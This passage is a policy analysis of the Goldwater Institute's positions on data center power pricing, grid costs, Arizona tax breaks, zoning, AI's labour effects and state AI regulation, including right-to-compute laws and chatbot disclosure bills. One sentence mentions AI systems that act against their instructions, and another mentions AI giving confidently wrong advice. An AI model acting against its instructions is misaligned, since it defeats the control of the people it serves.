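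To illustrate the difference, suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts, and during a heat wave the wholesale price jumps to $1,000 per megawatt-hour for four hours. The company could cut its use by 30 megawatts by postponing some computing, but the delay would cost it $50,000.

| | Fixed rate | Real-time pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Price per megawatt-hour during the spike | $80 | $1,000 |
| Cost of running at full power | $32,000 | $400,000 |
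| Saving from cutting 30 megawatts | $9,600 | $120,000 |
| Worth cutting? | No | Yes |

Under the fixed rate, the company keeps running. If its utility had to buy all that power on the wholesale market, the utility would pay $400,000, collect $32,000, and try to recover the difference from its customers later. Under real-time pricing, the company cuts back, leaving 30 more megawatts for everyone else on the grid.

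A company can protect itself from price spikes without losing the incentive to cut its power use. *Participatory Demand and New Large Loads in Electricity Markets* (Byers and Billimoria 2026) describes contracts in which a large user buys a set quantity ahead of time and settles any difference at the market price. If the data center in the example bought all 400 megawatt-hours in advance at $80 each, it could still earn $120,000 by leaving 120 of them unused.

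Ferraro recommends real-time pricing, higher charges at peak times, or agreements that let the utility reduce a customer's supply when the grid is under stress. He cites an International Energy Agency analysis estimating that existing systems could handle projected growth through 2035 if data centers cut or shifted their use during about 1 percent of hours (roughly 88 hours a year), but he warns that such estimates need caution. The general point is plausible, since the Mosbacher Institute (2025) at Texas A&M reports that about half of the country's generation and transmission capacity is idle at any given time.

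The weak point is that companies might not cut much. If postponing the work in the example cost $200,000, the company would run the data center through the spike and pay. Owners of expensive AI chips may often make that choice. If they do, the third option, which lets the utility reduce the load itself, would improve reliability more.

### Who pays for new lines and plants

Better prices would help ration the power available on a hot afternoon, but they would not determine who pays for a new transmission line. Byers and Billimoria leave that question for later work because transmission and distribution remain partly natural monopolies. A regulated utility normally recovers its grid spending through customers' rates. If it builds for a data center that never opens, or closes early, the remaining customers can be left paying for the construction.

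The institute's guide plays down this risk, saying that developers usually pay for the substations and lines that connect them and that many states now make large customers cover the cost of expansion. The institute was more careful by June. Its *New Report* (2026), which summarizes a second Ferraro paper, *Powering the AI Boom*, says a company can plan and build a data center in two or three years, while larger grid projects may take much longer. It recommends long-term contracts, phased construction and cost-sharing, so that developers commit themselves before ordinary customers take on the risk.

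*The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a review from Columbia University's energy policy center, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that future prices depend heavily on how well states carry out such protections, and that costs could otherwise shift to consumers. Regulators would have to write and enforce these rules. The institute accepts them for electricity, where it recognizes that one customer's decision can leave others with the bill.

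### Tax breaks

Arizona's tax incentives are awkward for an institute that challenged Phoenix's deal with the CityNorth developer in court. Springman and Beard list the incentives among the state's advantages and say laws from 2013 and 2016 sped up investment. They describe the tax break as open to businesses investing "up to $250 million", but Axios' *Arizona lawmakers weigh ending tax break for data centers* (2026) reports a minimum of $50 million in Maricopa or Pima County and $25 million elsewhere. Companies that meet the minimum are exempt from sales and use taxes on equipment for at least ten years. The exemption cost the state $1.4 million in 2020 and about $38.5 million in fiscal 2025.

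In January 2026, Governor Katie Hobbs asked the legislature to repeal the tax break, which she had voted for as a state senator. *Hobbs signs $18.3B bipartisan budget* (Blasdell, 2026) reports that lawmakers compromised in June on a three-year moratorium on new incentives. Companies that already had the exemption keep it, according to Kirwan (2026).

The CityNorth payment would have had much the same effect on the developer and the public budget as a tax exemption, because it would have been a share of the site's own taxes. A defender of the institute could still distinguish the two on the grounds that an exemption lets a company keep its own money, while CityNorth would have taken money from the treasury. Arizona's exemption also favors one industry, and only its larger projects, so a small firm that buys the same servers for its own office pays the tax. A more consistent libertarian position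 would be to exempt such equipment for every business or for none.

Springman and Beard's own reporting supports an argument against the incentives that they do not make. They complain that data centers have too little freedom to generate their own power, and they report that a later amendment denied the tax break to developers who built a power plant alongside the data center. The state had used the incentive to discourage the kind of project they want. Other free-market writers are more willing to criticize these deals. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) grants that residents are entitled to ask about tax abatements and that the largest operators do not always strike defensible bargains.

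### Zoning and property rights

Springman and Beard judge three cities by how each treated landowners. Mesa exempted sites already under consideration but requires waivers for later ones. Phoenix steered new centers toward areas that Springman and Beard say lack the necessary infrastructure. Tucson used its water rules to control land use. It has since adopted zoning rules for data centers, which took effect on September 4, according to Holland & Hart's *Data Centers in the Desert* (2026).

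Springman and Beard base their legal argument on Proposition 207, which Arizona voters passed in 2006. It lets owners seek compensation if a land-use law adopted after they bought their property lowers its value. They write that retroactive limits on data centers "violate" the act, but that overstates its effect. The act makes many restrictions expensive without forbidding them, and it exempts rules that protect public health and safety. The expense may deter some cities, and Phoenix already faces several claims.

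The institute took this argument to Pima County in September, after supervisors voted 3 to 2 to stop approving new data centers while they rewrote the zoning code. *Pima County narrowly passes 120-day data center moratorium* (Cree, 2026) reports that public health was one of the reasons. The institute sent a letter asking the county to rescind the ban, arguing that a county cannot halt lawful development merely to study an industry and also raising Proposition 207 (Schmidt, 2026, *Goldwater Institute Calls Pima County’s Data Center Ban Illegal*). Supervisor Jennifer Allen said the pause lasts four months because state law caps such moratoriums at that length. A cap implies that some moratoriums are legal, so the dispute is probably over whether the county had good enough grounds for this one.

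Asking the state to overrule cities is consistent with the institute's philosophy, which puts the owner's freedom above local control. There is also precedent in a 1996 Arizona law that made local building moratoriums a matter of statewide concern. A legislator relied on that law to challenge Chino Valley's ban on large renewable energy projects, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Legislator Request for Investigation* (2026). But neighbors have property rights as well, and a data center can harm them through noise or by drawing down groundwater. Timothy Sandefur would have neighbors sue for nuisance afterwards, but a judge may be reluctant to close a finished campus that cost billions.

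The call for state action is also politically risky, because a state that can force cities to allow data centers can also ban them. On August 31, Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, called for a statewide moratorium, largely because of coming cuts to the state's Colorado River water, according to Ferguson (2026), in *A golden goose and a gold rush*. In November, Democrats won the legislature and kept the governor's office, helped by the backlash against data centers. Priest (2026), in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*, expected regulation to cause early friction among them. If they do restrict data centers, the institute may end up defending cities that still want to allow them.

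### AI at work and at home

The institute turned from data centers to AI itself in August. In *Harnessing the Value of AI at Home and in the Workplace*, Ferraro (2026) argues that people debating AI count its downsides but overlook benefits that never appear in economic statistics. Americans spend about two hours a day on household activities, so help with cooking, repairs or planning could have substantial total value even if no one pays for it. His best evidence is a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, in which access to ChatGPT cut the time for professional writing tasks by 40 percent and raised quality by 18 percent. Ferraro admits that this does not prove a similar gain at home, and the rest of his case for household benefits consists of examples.

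On employment, he distinguishes jobs from the tasks that make them up. AI may take over drafting or summarizing while a lawyer still chooses the argument and takes responsibility for it. He expects AI to displace some workers but doubts it will cause mass unemployment. But none of the labor studies he cites is later than 2023, and one of the most important, by Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, predates ChatGPT.

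In the more recent *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers. The Banque de France (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had dropped more in exposed occupations, though total employment had not visibly fallen. Statistics Canada (2026) found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and found that young people were also faring worse in jobs with little exposure. These studies are compatible with Ferraro's doubts about mass unemployment. But he expects AI's effects to vary by occupation, region, firm and skill level, and does not mention age, which may matter most to someone looking for a first job.

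Ferraro acknowledges that AI can put users at risk by giving confident but wrong instructions, recommending unsafe repairs or exposing a family's private information. He does not discuss people who use AI to harm others, such as by hacking, or AI systems that act against their instructions. He recommends checking important answers, protecting sensitive data, labeling uncertainty and teaching people when to consult an expert, but he does not say which of these, if any, the law should require.

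## Where opponents of state AI regulation agree and divide

The institute has taken a position on state AI laws, though not in its own AI papers. On January 28, 2026, its director of state affairs, Brian Norman, signed a letter asking Congress to override some of them for a limited time. The letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), has 43 signatures, mostly from free-market and conservative groups and a few from technology trade associations.

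The signers argue that because AI products cross state lines, a patchwork of state laws forces companies that sell nationally to comply with many sets of rules. They say this raises prices for consumers and hurts start-ups most, because start-ups cannot absorb the legal costs as easily as large firms. They also object that a few strict states could set the rules for everyone. They want Congress to suspend certain state laws while it writes a national framework, with existing general laws still in force.

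Norman's signature commits the institute to little more than the principle of temporary preemption, because the letter does not list the laws Congress should override or give the length of the pause. The institute's position on the ten-year moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 is undocumented. The moratorium would also have affected little of the institute's own work, because *Goldwater's State Policy Handbook* (2025), a collection of its model bills, contains none on AI.

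### Three positions on the right

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also signed the letter. Those who want Congress to act think that one state's rules cause problems in every other state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and other business groups argued that products would be held back even in states without AI rules, because companies would build a single national version to satisfy the stricter states.

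ALEC and Montana's Frontier Institute put more weight on states restraining themselves. *State AI Policy Toolkit* (Morabito, 2026), ALEC's guide for legislators, advises them to rely on existing laws where possible and to regulate harmful conduct instead of the technology. It describes the fight over federal preemption without taking a side. Its leading proposal is the right to compute, under which a state may restrict the use of computing tools only narrowly and for a compelling reason. The State Policy Network has published a defense of the idea by Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group.

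Other conservatives want states to remain free to set guardrails. In a statement collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, the Heritage Foundation warned that the 2025 proposal threatened "legitimate state efforts to curb Big Tech's worst abuses" and offered no federal safeguards in their place. Seventeen Republican governors also wrote to the Senate to oppose it.

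Some people and groups hold two of these positions at once. The Abundance Institute and Michigan's Mackinac Center signed the January letter and also campaign for the right to compute. Thierer greeted Montana's bill with "BOOM … THIS IS THE WAY!" Montana's governor signed that bill and was among the 17 who opposed the moratorium. So opponents of state regulation divide most sharply over whether to trust Congress with the decision. ALEC, the State Policy Network, the Frontier Institute, Cato, Reason, Heritage and Heartland did not sign the January letter, but that does not prove they opposed it.

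### Congress and the White House

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put the moratorium into their budget bill. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, joined a bipartisan letter warning that it would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level", according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. President Trump backed another attempt later that year, as Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) reported. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG, 2025) published a letter from 36 attorneys general opposing it.

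Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025, directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly overrides laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces these steps and notes that none is a statute. Without a statute, the task force has to persuade a judge to block a state law that Congress could override directly.

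In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A group of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it (StateScoop, *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*). Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors, or rules for businesses and people who use AI.

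Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan now wants "floor preemption", which would keep state laws more protective than federal law and displace weaker ones. In December, Trahan (2026) argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters had backed guardrails and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them.

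A federal floor would be nearly the opposite of what the January letter requested, because the strictest states would keep their laws and the most permissive would have to meet a federal minimum. A state's right to compute would not exempt it from that minimum, because a state cannot override an act of Congress. But Trump could veto the bill, and in a Cato commentary, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees the veto threat as an opening for light regulation. As of early December, Congress had not passed a general override, so state AI laws remained in force unless a court blocked them.

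### The right to compute in court

Montana enacted the first right to compute law, SB 212, in April 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires that restrictions on the private ownership or use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Computational resources include almost anything that processes information, including hardware, software, algorithms and networks.

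Suppose a Montana city copied a disclosure rule from HB 2311, a chatbot bill that Arizona considered in 2026, and a company that runs a companion chatbot objected. According to the Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2311*, the operator would have to tell users that they were dealing with AI, either with a notice that stays on the screen or with one shown at the start of each session and at least every three hours after that. SB 212 does not create a special right to sue, so the company would have to challenge the rule through ordinary legal procedures.

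The company would first have to show that the rule restricts a lawful use of computing. A chatbot is a computational resource, but the city could argue that a notice restricts nothing, since the chatbot still answers every question. The company could reply that it designed the chatbot to stay in character and that the notices interfere with this "intended use", which the act protects. The company might also have to show that the rule infringes property or free expression. The act mentions those rights in a clause that a judge could read either as describing all such restrictions or as setting a separate condition.

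If the company succeeded, the city would have to show that the rule served a compelling interest. The act lists several, including "addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public", which fits a chatbot that passes for a person. The city would also need evidence that the notices were necessary. Sievers (2026), in *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can't keep pace*, cites a survey in which about 20 percent of high school students said they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with a chatbot. This suggests that teenagers can become attached to chatbots, but not that they mistake them for people.

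Finally, the city would have to show that no less restrictive rule would work. The company could ask why adults need a reminder every three hours and point out that Arizona's bill originally required notices only for minors. The city would have a better chance of defending one notice per session. Without SB 212, the city would usually need only a reasonable basis for regulating a business, although the company could still bring a free-speech claim under the Constitution. Thierer said this change in the burden of proof would make innovators "innocent until proven guilty", according to Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*.

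The result would probably be different if the Montana legislature passed the rule itself. SB 212 applies to state laws as well as city ordinances, but it is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can make exceptions to it. In practice it constrains cities, counties and agencies more than the legislature. A constitutional amendment proposed in New Hampshire could have bound the legislature too, but the state House killed it.

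ALEC's *Right to Compute Act* uses Montana's test almost word for word. It omits the one new duty in Montana's law, which requires operators of critical infrastructure controlled by certain AI systems to write a risk management policy after deployment. Supporters sometimes overstate the Montana law's safeguards. The Mackinac Center told Michigan readers that the law requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review, but the enacted text requires neither. Montana's final act dropped language from an earlier draft that limited compelling interests to "public health or safety", which leaves governments more room to regulate.

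One objection is that the right to compute protects companies more than individuals. Companies own most of the computing power that governments want to regulate and can afford to sue, while a chatbot user who wants to know whether they are talking to a person or a machine gains nothing. Supporters answer that regulation favors the largest companies. Representative Keith Ammon, who sponsored New Hampshire's amendment, said he did not want "three giant companies controlling the whole space". Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server.

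The reply is stronger for start-ups than for families. Barkley and Chinault's main example of a rule based on computing power is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They concede that its thresholds were meant for only the largest developers, but they worry that later laws could lower them.

ALEC's guide includes six other model policies. One would ban taxes that single out AI, and another would confirm that discrimination is illegal whatever tool someone uses. Two would extend criminal laws to deepfake child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The fifth would create an advisory AI office, modeled on Utah's, that could grant firms temporary relief from state rules, much like a regulatory sandbox. The last is a resolution favoring market solutions and enforcement of existing rules. So ALEC supports some state AI laws, provided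 they address a harm it considers proven.

### Arizona's vetoed bills

Arizona's HB 2592 applied a similar idea to state agencies alone. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2592* lists four conditions that an agency would have had to meet before adopting a rule specifically on AI or computing:

- The legislature had expressly authorized it to address a specific harm.
- The rule was the least restrictive way to do so.
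- The benefit clearly outweighed the effects on innovation and competition.
- The rule did not create a barrier to entry or an advantage for an established firm.

An agency that wanted to require chatbot notices would therefore have needed specific authority from the legislature. Even then, the fourth condition could have blocked the rule, because almost any compliance cost makes it a little harder for a new firm to enter the market. The legislature could still have regulated AI as it liked. As introduced, the Arizona House of Representatives' *artificial intelligence; state agencies; rules* (2026) also required the legislature to ratify temporary AI rules, but lawmakers later removed that requirement.

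The House gave the bill final approval by 32 to 23 on June 9, and Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed it ten days later. Hobbs called it redundant and said it would create barriers to the efficient and responsible adoption of AI.

The Goldwater Institute's position on HB 2592 is undocumented. The Senate's fact sheet doesn't mention it, and the Arizona House of Representatives' *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2026) for a February hearing lists a presentation on government efficiency by another think tank, the Cicero Institute. The legislature's sign-in and lobbying records would be the place to look for a position. The bill resembles two proposals in the Goldwater Institute's handbook. The Agency Accountability Act would require specific legislative authority for every regulation, and the Right to Earn a Living Act would make agencies justify licensing rules. But these ideas are common among free-market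 groups, so the resemblance does not show that the institute worked on the bill.

Hobbs vetoed HB 2311, the chatbot bill, on the same day, but because she considered it too weak. Tony Rivero, a Republican, sponsored the bill, and it passed the Senate 28 to 0 on reconsideration. It required notices, as well as measures against sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. Only the attorney general could seek penalties, which were capped at $500,000 per operator. Hobbs objected that the bill barred families from suing, limited their damages and restricted the state's ability to act. The Goldwater Institute's position on this bill is undocumented too.

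Google supported HB 2311 and told the House committee that it already used all the safeguards then in the bill. A state AI law may cost a large company very little if it requires what the company already does, while smaller rivals have to change their practices to comply. Google's position supports the January letter's point about start-ups, but it also shows that the technology industry does not oppose every state rule.

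### What a patchwork costs

Opponents often cite the number of AI bills in state legislatures. Morabito's figures show that most of those bills fail:

| Year | State AI bills introduced | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 130 | At least 20 |
| 2024 | More than 600 | Nearly 100 |
| 2025 | Well over 1,000 | About 118 |

Even the number of enacted laws is a poor measure of cost. According to Morabito, at least 46 states have laws on AI-generated child sexual abuse material or intimate deepfakes, the same harms that ALEC's model bills address. Similar laws add little to a company's costs. If one state required a chatbot notice every three hours and another every two, the company could show the notice every two hours everywhere. Costs rise faster when states define the same system differently or require separate audits and reports. The January letter does not estimate these costs.

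Colorado is the opponents' best example. Its 2024 AI Act regulated the use of AI in "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs and housing, and Governor Jared Polis signed it while expressing concern about its effect on industry. In May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued, Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires notice. The change suggests that the burden worried state officials as well as lobbyists. But Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled and without an act of Congress, which supports the view that states can correct their mistakes.

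### Whether existing law is enough

ALEC and the Abundance Institute argue that most AI harms are already illegal. An employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a manager or a program makes the choice. Barkley and Chinault cite a joint statement by four federal agencies under President Biden that existing laws apply to automated systems, and similar guidance from the attorneys general of Connecticut and Massachusetts.

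Supporters of state AI laws reply that a law can apply and still be impossible to enforce. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, argued against the moratorium on the grounds that regulators often need transparency about an AI system before they can enforce discrimination or injury law. A rejected applicant may never learn that a program scored the application, let alone what it measured. A notice or testing requirement would give the applicant or the attorney general information with which to start a case. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, similarly complained that Colorado's replacement law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

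These supporters also appeal to democratic choice. The 36 attorneys general wrote that states had already passed targeted laws against scams, deepfakes and harmful chatbot interactions, and that a federal ban on state AI laws would keep states from responding to new threats. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favors AI rules, told Pluribus News that polls consistently show public support for regulation. He compared inaction on AI with the failure to regulate social media in time.

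ALEC accepts part of this argument, that existing law has gaps. It proposed deepfake bills because older criminal laws might not cover synthetic images. But it wants evidence of a gap before a state acts. In its guide, it praises Utah, whose AI office studied mental health chatbots before the legislature passed a law on them. When a system is hidden, however, a state may need a disclosure law to get that evidence.

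### One state's law, another state's residents

The January letter's complaint that a few states could set national standards combines two different problems. A court may apply one state's law to events in another state, or a company may decide that it is cheaper to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, even though no court requires it.

The Goldwater Institute addressed the first problem in July 2026, in a case about vaping products. Buyers had sued the tobacco company Altria over its investment in the e-cigarette maker Juul. A federal judge allowed class actions that applied California's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, to purchases across 27 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also opposed the ruling. In a brief written by Timothy Sandefur, the Goldwater Institute urged the Ninth Circuit appeals court not to apply the California law to people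 elsewhere, according to the institute's *California's Antitrust Laws Are Too Irrational to Spread to Other States* (2026).

The brief is not about AI, and its argument would not apply to most of the patchwork problem. A California rule for chatbots offered in California governs business inside the state. If an operator also uses the required notice in Arizona, it does so by choice, even if the commercial pressure is strong. The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sold in the state even though much of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The brief's reasoning would apply more directly if a court used California's AI law to decide a dispute between an Arizona user and a company over a chatbot the user had never opened in California.
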